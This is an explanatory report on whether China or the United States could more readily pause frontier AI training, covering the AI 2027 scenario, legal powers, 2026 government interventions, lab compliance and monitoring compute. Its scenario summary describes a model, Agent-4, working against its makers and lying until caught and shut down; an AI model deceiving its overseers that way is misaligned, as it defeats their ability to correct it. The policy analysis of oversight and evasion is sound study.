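# Could China pause or slow AI more readily than the United States?

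## The AI 2027 scenario and the question it raised

A pause in AI development halts the training of models above a given level of capability or computing power, either for a set time or until some condition is met. A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of development without halting it. People who propose either one mostly fear a "loss of control", in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it, and they want time for safety research to catch up. The most common objection is that if the United States stopped, China would carry on and take the lead. American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the world's frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

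That reply is a claim about what Chinese leaders want, and it leaves open what they could do if they wanted something else. Intuition tends to suggest that China could stop an industry faster than the United States, because a one-party state has no opposition in the legislature and no independent courts to hold up an order. The US government must reckon with Congress, lawsuits and some of the richest companies in the world. Whether the intuition is right matters for any kind of pause. Washington needs some idea of whether Beijing could follow if it means to stop alone, and for a joint pause each government has to believe that the other can make its own laboratories (the companies and institutes that train frontier models) obey. The question became practical in 2026, when American AI companies called for slower progress and Beijing rejected the idea.

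### China in the scenario

Much of the argument goes back to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story. It describes month by month how AI might go from clumsy assistants to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human at every intellectual task. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable, and the other authors were Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. *AI 2027* draws on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Two invented companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent, stand in for the leading American and Chinese laboratories. In October 2027 the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

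In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models) in mid-2026, because American export controls keep the best chips out. DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The General Secretary has always preferred factories to software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he begins to nationalise AI research. At first the companies only share ideas. By the end of the year they are sharing trained models and dividing work between their data centres, and eventually the best researchers all join a collective under DeepCent. The state builds a Centralized Development Zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends more than 80% of new chips there.

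By August 2027 China's share of world compute has slipped to 10%, against 20% for OpenBrain alone and 70% for all American companies together. DeepCent now uses almost all of the Chinese share, and more than half of it is at Tianwan. *AI 2027* describes this centralization as China's "only advantage", meaning an advantage in racing, because China gets more out of its chips by pooling them and a single site is easier to defend against American hackers. A reader might infer that centralization would also make stopping easier. If one project on one site does nearly all of a country's frontier training, and the project answers to the Party, then one order should be enough to halt it.

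In the story, nobody in Beijing gives that order. China wants an agreement, as the weaker side in an arms race usually would, and approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, but without success. When the American public learns in October that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its makers, China joins European leaders, India, Israel and Russia in demanding a pause, though DeepCent keeps training throughout.

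### Who slows down, and how

In AI 2027, a small committee decides whether to slow down. After a whistleblower leaks a memo about the suspect system, Agent-4, the White House expands its existing contract with OpenBrain and sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, and by the same margin to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The authority to slow down therefore comes from a contract with one company. Congress issues subpoenas but passes no law ordering a slowdown.

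OpenBrain then slows down briefly, in the sense given above, but never stops training new models. It cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, gathers proof that Agent-4 has been lying, and shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, is easier to monitor and much weaker. It speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

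The government turns to the rival American companies only afterwards, and for a different reason. OpenBrain has used up its lead, and the President wants to restore it. He uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a note that this is politically and legally possible because the companies' leaders cooperate, bringing no lawsuits and accepting token payments in return for places in the merged organisation. Oddly, the most forceful government action in the "slowdown" speeds up one company. It also leaves the United States with something close to the centralized project that China built a year earlier.

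By December 2027 China's AI systems have roughly caught up with those of the United States, but OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's compute, and Chinese leaders expect to fall behind for good. They want a mutual slowdown and consider going to war if they cannot get one. Diplomats discuss options including a complete halt, a joint research project and an international inspectorate modeled on the nuclear one. Neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the available technology to catch the other cheating. They reach no agreement, and the United States tightens its export controls.

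The passage most relevant to the question is set in January 2028, when DeepCent suspects that its model has the same hidden flaw as Agent-4. Its managers see no way to slow down without falling further behind, so they look for a safety method that would not reduce performance. Many experts claim to have one. The Party, out of wishful thinking, orders DeepCent to adopt such a method, and it fails. Only American sabotage slows China, cutting its rate of progress by about 25% in December and 40% by February.

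China never pauses in either ending of AI 2027. In the race ending, the General Secretary is frightened by American power and by what Chinese safety researchers have told him. He offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause treaty, but the American President refuses because the United States is winning. In the slowdown ending, the two countries sign a treaty in mid-2028 that their AI systems have negotiated. It provides for new chips that will run only approved AI, but the AI-driven boom in robots and factories continues.

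*AI 2027* tries to predict what will happen, and its notes say that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, though the authors do think slowing was the better choice. The scenario records what some well-informed people found plausible in early 2025. It is not evidence about how the Chinese state works, and it describes the Chinese side in far less detail than the American one. It includes no committee votes in Beijing and no reluctant company bosses, and it assumes that DeepCent does as it is told.

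Events have also diverged from the premise. The nationalisation that AI 2027 sets in mid-2026 has not happened, and late in the year DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and China's other leading laboratories are still separate companies. Nor is there an obvious sign that the General Secretary has committed to the race, as he does in the scenario. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). According to Chan, they want AI as a general-purpose technology that will lift many sectors of the economy. If that is right, Beijing has no single project at a single site to shut down. An order to stop would have to reach several competing firms.

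### "Does the PRC not take a pause?"

Vice President JD Vance has said that he read the scenario. Ross Douthat of the New York Times interviewed Kokotajlo on a podcast in May 2025, under the title *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, and released a conversation with Vance six days later. In that conversation, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat (2025) asked whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said that he did not know. He said that part of the arms race is the question "if we take a pause, does the PRC not take a pause", and that if China did not pause, Americans might find themselves enslaved to AI under Chinese control.

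Douthat had asked what the American government could do, and Vance replied with a worry about what the Chinese government would choose. The two are connected, since a president who expected China to race ahead would have a strong reason not to use whatever powers he had, but the reply left the original question unanswered. Vance also did not dismiss a pause, as an official committed to beating China might have done. He is usually more combative. Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'* reports him telling the radio host Glenn Beck that the United States is ahead of China in AI and that keeping its dominance will be critical.

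Companies that stood to profit from the belief that China will not stop have promoted it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the software company Palantir and the data company Scale AI pointed to China when pressing for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI. Scale's Alexandr Wang warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Both companies won large defence contracts in the same period, worth up to $10 billion in Palantir's case. Their financial interest is a reason to want evidence about China before accepting the claim, though it does not show that the claim is false.

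*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises an interview in which Kokotajlo argues that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He now thinks an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. If he is right, it matters less whether Beijing could order a pause, because Chinese laboratories would slow down without an order. His own scenario illustrates a limit to this argument, because OpenBrain slows down in October 2027 and DeepCent has drawn level by December. When the leader slows down, a follower can still advance until it catches up, and by then it may have learned to do its own research.

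He and his colleagues would prefer a deal. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in 2026, presents their recommendation as a story. In it, the United States and China ban runaway AI-driven AI research, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each side audits the other's data centres, and Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that American inspectors could account for at least 98.5% of China's chips. The authors give something like this a 5–20% chance of happening.

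Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any version of the deal would be acceptable to both governments. Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier, and he thinks Washington would refuse those terms. He also thinks Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. This is a serious difficulty, but it concerns what the two governments would accept. Friedman and Kokotajlo disagree about whether China would go along with a slowdown, as do Vance and the people who want to pause, though their disagreement is less developed. Very little of this writing addresses the narrower question of whether a Chinese government that wanted to stop could do so more easily than an American one. Plan A assumes that it could, since under the plan each country regulates its own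 companies.

### Three questions in one

Whether China could pause AI more readily than the United States depends on three questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether each government has the legal authority and administrative capacity to order laboratories to stop, and how fast it can use them. The second is whether the laboratories would comply, which depends on how many there are, who owns them, how easily officials can see what they are training, and what they stand to gain by evading the order. The third is whether each country's leaders want a pause at all, and on what terms.

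A government can have some of these without the others, as in *AI 2027*. The American government in the scenario has power over one company through a contract, gets five others to comply by bargaining with their bosses, and has the will to slow down by a margin of only two votes. The scenario assumes the Chinese government has power and compliance, but its leaders want a pause only if the Americans pause too.

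Separating these questions also clarifies what each piece of evidence can show. Beijing's rejection of a slowdown in 2026 is evidence about willingness, but not about whether Chinese officials could enforce one. The Party's hold over Chinese business is evidence about power, and perhaps about compliance, but a government that can stop an industry may prefer to push it forward. China is usually seen as having all the power it needs to pause AI but no wish to do so. For the United States, the usual worry is that its leaders might one day badly want a pause but have no quick legal way to impose it.

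## What each government could order, and how fast

Neither China nor the United States has a law written to stop the training of AI models. Both have laws on exports, foreign investment and emergencies, and in 2026 both governments stretched such laws to control AI companies in new ways. For an immediate pause, either government would have to use these laws or pressure the companies without legal authority.

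### From the Party leadership to the ministries

The Communist Party's Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee, both of which Xi Jinping leads as General Secretary, make China's biggest decisions. Ministries and agencies then write the rules. These agencies can be very close to the Party's leaders. For example, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, is also the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs.

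Ordinary rule-making in China can still take more than a year. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the steps for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in an app. The Communist Party began to worry about them in 2017, and its Central Committee called for measures on 7 December 2020. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft regulation in August 2021 and issued the binding version with three other agencies on 31 December, almost 13 months after the Central Committee's call. It moved faster on chatbots. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and the agency had a draft ready by April 2023 and finished the rules in July.

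The 2021 regulation set up an algorithm register, which has operated since 2022. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion has to assess the algorithm's security and file information on how it trained it, including the datasets. Later regulations brought chatbots into the register. The filings would give officials some help in enforcing a pause, because they show which companies have been training which models. But a company has to file only if it offers a service to the public, so a laboratory can train a model for its own use without filing anything.

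In 2023, Chinese regulators came close to controlling AI training with a draft rule that would have required all training data to comply with the government's information controls. That would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times article republished by The Star. The final version covered only output that the general public could see. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, says in the article that some influential technology companies have successfully lobbied for changes to rules while they were still drafts.

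Regulators have much more control over release. A company has to complete a security assessment before it opens a chatbot to the public, and officials can delay a product by not approving it. They slowed approvals for self-driving systems after a crash in March 2025 killed three students.

### Three Chinese interventions in 2026

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. Its founders began in Beijing and moved the company to Singapore in mid-2025. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* recounts that on 29 December they announced Manus was joining Meta, the owner of Facebook. The sale was worth about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 an office of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered both sides to undo it. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the decision was a single sentence, with no explanation.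 The legal basis was evidently China's security review measures for foreign investment, in force since 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) says this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI.

On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, so Beijing's basis for jurisdiction was unclear. *Steering the Ship*, an analysis by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, argues that the measures applied because they cover foreigners who acquire Chinese assets indirectly. Manus had moved its algorithms, data and research team abroad without technology export licences or the other approvals it needed, so on this reading they were still legally Chinese assets. The consultancy Trivium China (2026) wrote the day after the order that it could not tell how Beijing claimed jurisdiction, or what Beijing could do if Meta ignored the order. Meta was reportedly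 preparing to comply anyway. It had no obvious way to challenge the order in court, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final.

The order came four months after the announcement, which is not especially fast, but with it a planning agency undid a completed deal in another country without giving a reason.

The limits on foreign travel are less formal. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 26 May 2026) reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the restrictions as informal, with researchers surrendering their passports to their employers. China's exit law lets government departments use national security grounds to stop citizens from leaving, but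 officials seem to have arranged these restrictions through the companies without publishing a rule. They could order companies to stop training in the same way.

Chinese regulators also often call executives in for talks, sometimes to reprimand them and sometimes to sound them out. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, describes a month of such meetings. The Ministry of Commerce, which oversees exports, led them, and the state planning agency attended, as did companies including Alibaba, the TikTok owner ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. They discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones and those with open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone can download. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as national security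 offences. They had not decided whether to impose limits or what the limits would cover. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or could offer them only inside China.

The Chinese state restricted who could own an AI company, where its researchers could travel and perhaps who could use its models. None of these measures limited what a laboratory could train, and many were meant to keep Chinese AI strong. They are still decent evidence that officials can improvise when existing rules do not cover what they want.

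### What American law can reach

The Defense Production Act, which the President uses to shut down rival laboratories in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, is mainly a law for getting things made. It lets the President put defence contracts ahead of other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. An inventive administration could try to claim data centres for government work to crowd out a training run, but the act contains no general power to ban an activity for being dangerous. It is better suited to gathering information. President Biden used it in *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

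Emergency economic powers are an even worse fit. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a threat from abroad can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. That could hurt a laboratory with foreign investors, suppliers or customers, but would hardly affect an American company training a model on its own chips in Texas. The act also protects "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the act would be a weaker legal basis than export law even for restricting foreign users.

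Export controls are the fastest of these tools. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for specified exports as soon as the letter arrives. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these letters avoid the usual public consultation, and that the department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Training a model inside the United States exports nothing, but giving controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as an export. A letter could therefore keep a laboratory's foreign researchers away from a model's weights, which would slow down a laboratory that depends on them, though their American colleagues could carry on.

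### The June order to Anthropic

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic, the American laboratory behind Claude, received one of these letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. It complied under protest, writing in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

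According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), two provisions were supposed to justify the order. A provision in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The dispute behind the order was about hacking. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

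The order did not last long. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) notes that Fable returned to public use on 30 June, after 18 days. Reuters still described Mythos in July as available only to trusted American organisations, while *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, says the Commerce Department cancelled all the restrictions. Both could be right if Anthropic chose to keep access narrow.

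The order's legality is doubtful. The department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Fable's users never receive the model itself. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before Fable became available again.

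The fastest government order to a frontier laboratory in 2026 was American. It took effect within hours, despite its weak legal basis, because Anthropic obeyed it before disputing it. But the order covered only access to two finished models, so Anthropic could keep training new ones.

### Voluntary testing and three proposals

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which companies can give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before other trusted partners get it. The National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order does not bind developers, and under section 3(c) nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing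 of new models, whether for development or release.

The scheme may be less voluntary in practice. FDD links the June letter to Anthropic releasing Fable without going through the testing period. Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch. Either way, other companies had reason to cooperate afterwards. On 26 June, another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

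In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they have since agreed, also voluntarily, to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January.

Congress could grant the missing power, and by early December 2026 it had three serious proposals to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill on audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam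 Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, deals directly with the pace of development. The regulator could limit how fast companies' models grow in capability, or limit the inputs to development, presumably including compute. Most of the provisions would take 18 months to come into force, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. None of the three proposals is law, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

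### A six-month suspension in both systems

Suppose each government wanted to suspend for six months all training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations, the general reporting threshold in Biden's order. The table shows the most likely route in each country. The times are rough estimates, based where possible on the cases above.

| Step | Who signs | Authority | Who can contest it | Estimated time |
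|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: decision | Politburo Standing Committee, in practice Xi | The Party's leadership of the state | Other leaders, in private | Days to weeks |
| China: written notice | Central Committee and State Council offices, or several ministries together | Party directive and the State Council's general powers | Ministries and companies, while officials are drafting | 1–4 weeks |
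| China: instructions to laboratories | Cyberspace Administration, industry ministry, local bureaus | The notice | Companies, by private appeal to officials | Days |
| US: decision | President | Defense Production Act or an emergency declaration | Congress, subject to a veto | Days to weeks |
| US: orders to laboratories | Commerce Secretary | Powers the President delegates | Laboratories and affected customers, in court | Hours to days |
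| US: first court ruling | Federal district judge | The Constitution and the statutes cited | The losing side, on appeal | 1–4 weeks |
| US: final ruling | Appeals court or Supreme Court | The same | Nobody, except Congress by changing the law | 2–12 months |

The Chinese estimate assumes that the leadership skips ordinary rule-making. If the Cyberspace Administration wrote a regulation and asked for comments, three months would be quick and a year normal. A joint notice from the Party and the government is faster, and Beijing used one to end most for-profit school tutoring in 2021. Drafting would still take time, because officials have no register of training runs and would have to decide how to count computing operations and whether to exempt military work. A company could do little in court against the notice, because China's Administrative Litigation Law does not let courts hear suits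 against orders of general application.

An American president could probably issue the first orders at least as fast as China's government could, but a laboratory with billions of dollars at stake could sue the same day and ask a judge to freeze the order while the case went on. The closest precedent is from 1952, when President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A district judge ruled against him after three weeks, and the Supreme Court after eight. The pending bills would not help the government's case, since judges might ask why Congress was debating a power the President claimed to have already.

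Because the suspension lasts only six months, its effect depends almost entirely on the first court ruling. If the judge temporarily blocked the order, large training runs could resume within a month. If the judge let it stand during the lawsuit, which is more likely when the government can point to a specific danger, most of the six months might pass before a higher court decided whether it was legal. In China, the equivalent uncertainty comes before an order is issued, while ministries and companies can still argue over the draft.

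Export letters would be a legally safer but weaker option for an American president. The Commerce Department could send one to every large laboratory in an afternoon. Congress has exempted export controls from the law usually used to challenge agency actions, so a plaintiff would have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The letters would disrupt laboratories that employ many foreign researchers, but they would not suspend any training.

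If the SAFE AI Act became law and its halting orders covered training, the Commerce Secretary could suspend large training runs about as quickly as a Chinese ministry could, and the labs would have far fewer grounds to challenge the order in court. Congress might need from a few months to two years to pass such a statute, and companies would lobby over the draft much as they do in Beijing.

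## Whether the laboratories would comply

China's leading AI laboratories are mostly private companies, but the Manus order and the travel curbs on AI researchers in 2026 suggest that Beijing has real control over them, which some people who doubt that China could pause deny. The Communist Party also has routine ways to influence these companies. Large ones usually have a Party committee, and in 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with the right to appoint a director.

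A better reason for doubt is that an order from Xi would pass through many officials before it reached a data centre. They would have to find the training runs, check that the runs had stopped and report back honestly. Many of these officials are employed by city or provincial governments that want their AI companies to grow.

### Bargaining and campaigns

Political scientists call this kind of system "fragmented authoritarianism". Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed the idea in the 1980s while studying Chinese energy policy. The top leaders set the direction, but ministries and provinces bargain over the details and carry out the policy in ways that suit them. A province has the same rank as a ministry, so a minister cannot simply give a governor orders. If the two disagree, someone more senior has to step in, and senior leaders have limited time.

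Local governments could lose a lot from an AI pause. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes provinces and cities competing to attract talent and invest in AI, chips and robotics. In 2025, for example, funds belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai. An official in one of these cities who shut down Z.ai's training would hurt the city's own investment.

Outsiders have little direct evidence of how local officials would behave. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of AI policy in the United States, China and France, found that English-language sources cover Chinese implementation unevenly. Past enforcement of air-pollution rules gives some idea. After Beijing launched a national clean-air plan in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. In 2016, environmental officials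 in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the city's air sensors to lower the readings. Enforcement improved when the central government sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities.

Those inspections were an example of campaign-style enforcement, in which Beijing pursues a priority through a short, intense effort instead of steady regulation. The leadership announces the priority, sends teams from the capital and makes clear that careers depend on the result. Local officials then often comply quickly, and sometimes go further than Beijing wanted. After a while the inspectors go home and the leadership turns to other matters. A campaign could probably enforce a six-month suspension of large training runs, but it would be a poor way to monitor data centres for ten years.

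### Ant, bitcoin and gene-edited babies

In autumn 2020 Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma founded, was about to raise more than $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest share offering in history. On 24 October Ma gave a speech complaining that Chinese regulators stifled innovation. Regulators called him in on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the offering, two days before trading was to begin. Ant did not fight the decision. It spent the next few years restructuring under official supervision, and in 2023 regulators fined it about $1 billion.

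Ant was private, rich and popular, and the state stopped its share listing in ten days. This was easy for regulators because one company needed permission for a public event on a known date. Releasing a chatbot in China is quite similar, but a training run needs no approval. Once officials knew about a run, the head of a Chinese laboratory would be in much the same position as Ant's founder, Jack Ma.

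Bitcoin miners were harder to stop. They run computers that compete to process transactions in return for new coins, and most of them used to be in China. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) put China's share of the world's mining power at 75.5% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, so it was already falling before the government banned mining that summer. China's reported share then dropped to about zero in July and August, but *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) shows it back at 22.29% in September and 21.11% the following January.

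The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance did not believe miners had rebuilt so much in a month. Its estimates rely on location data from groups of miners, who can disguise where they are. It thought many had carried on throughout the summer and hidden behind foreign internet addresses. Still, the ban must have made most Chinese miners switch off for a time, and many moved abroad. Total mining power worldwide, which nobody can hide in this way, fell to 57 exahashes (quintillions of guesses) per second on 27 June. By late December it had recovered to 194, close to the level before the ban.

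China has not fully enforced its ban on bitcoin mining, and a substantial illegal industry survives five years later. Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025), relaying a Reuters report, attributes the recovery to cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in some energy-rich provinces, and estimates China's share of world capacity at 15–20%. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) puts China's share at 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the third largest in the world. The two figures come from different firms, so the apparent fall may not be real.

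Cryptocurrency mining is easier to hide than frontier training. Each mining machine works almost independently, so an owner can put a few dozen in a shed beside a small dam. A frontier training run needs thousands of expensive chips that exchange data constantly, usually in one place and for weeks or months. Running a trained model is more like mining because it takes far fewer chips. If a Chinese pause also tried to restrict the use of existing models, people would probably evade that restriction, as some miners evaded the mining ban.

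He Jiankui's experiment involved even less equipment. A biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, he edited the genes of human embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born from these embryos in 2018, and Chinese regulators seem to have learned of them that November, when the rest of the world did. Official guidelines from 2003 already prohibited implanting edited embryos but carried no serious penalty. Investigators found that He had forged ethical review documents. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime.

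Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans to create gene-edited babies, and no regulator in either country acted on them, so the failure was not unique to China. But the case shows that a small team can make substantial progress before the Chinese state notices. Nobody could train a frontier model with such modest resources in 2026, but a few researchers with a moderate number of chips could develop a more efficient training method, and a pause that covered only large training runs would not apply to them.

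### How many laboratories would have to stop

A pause would have to cover only the companies that can train a frontier model. There is no official count, but ten or so is a reasonable estimate. They include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, and perhaps Baidu, Huawei and StepFun. Reports often say that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, but most of these are small or adapted from another developer's model, and their makers could not train a frontier model themselves. Officials could gather the chief executives of the frontier companies in one room, and the Ministry of Commerce has already held meetings with several of these companies.

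None of the ten is a traditional state-owned enterprise with a chairman chosen by the Party. Alibaba and Tencent have shareholders all over the world. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot raised venture capital, some of it from Alibaba. Their owners would lose money in a pause and would ask for exemptions. But the companies depend on the state for licences, and the example of Ant is recent enough for them to remember.

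Officials could also enforce limits through the data centres. Start-ups often rent their chips from the big cloud companies, which could cut them off. The state has also planned much of the infrastructure. Yu describes a national scheme, launched in 2022, under which China has built clusters of data centres in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheap. The central government should know where the largest clusters are, but it may not know what each tenant is running, and local officials with half-empty data centres have little reason to ask. Some Chinese companies also train models on rented chips in South-East Asia. Beijing could order them to stop, but it would have trouble checking whether they had.

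A pause could not recall models that Chinese laboratories have already released with open weights, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026), because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running and modifying them. This matters less while the released models are not themselves dangerous, since a pause is meant to prevent more capable ones. But if a laboratory released a dangerous model a week before the pause, no government could get it back.

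### What officials would have to monitor

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out what a government would need to restrain AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Barnett proposes banning training runs above a certain amount of compute and moving all sizeable clusters of AI chips into data centres that the government monitors. Inspectors would have to be able to tell training from ordinary use. The government would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research into ways of training powerful models with less compute.

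Monitoring AI training is more feasible now than it may be later. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the best chips. But chips are spreading, partly through smuggling, which leaves no proper records, and developers are learning to train models across several separate sites. If a laboratory could train a frontier model on many small clusters, each below the size that officials monitor, AI training would become much harder to detect, as bitcoin mining is when it is spread across small sites.

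Better algorithms cause a similar problem. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The six-month suspension considered earlier would stop runs above 10²⁶ operations. If research continued at its usual pace, a laboratory could end the six months able to match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start with between 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.8 × 10²⁵, well under the limit. The government would have to keep lowering the threshold or restrict the research. Restricting research gets much harder if AI systems can do it themselves.

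Preventing the training of a dangerous model is also much easier than controlling the model afterwards. Training might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips in a single cluster can run the trained model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett thinks that verifying a model's deletion is an unsolved problem, and doubts that governments will recognise the point of no return before they pass it.

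These difficulties apply to both countries, but China may have an advantage in monitoring researchers. Barnett suggests that governments could track the relatively few people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly. This would not work if those people moved to a country that refused to cooperate. China already restricts foreign travel by its leading AI staff, whatever its reasons. An American government would find it very hard to do the same.

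### Compliance in the United States

The American laboratories would be easy to find. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI do nearly all the country's frontier training, and their largest data centres are visible from space. To hide a training run from the government, a laboratory would also have to hide it from its own staff. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter in favour of pacing, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026), and some of them would presumably report a secret run.

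American companies are more likely than Chinese ones to resist in public. They can sue, lobby to change the law, and help elect different lawmakers. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Chinese companies also lobby, but they cannot help vote the ruling party out of office.

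The United States has paused a line of research before. On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House announced a pause in funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, put it into effect the same day with *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). According to the federal health department's question-and-answer document, *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and wrote to the scientists in charge.

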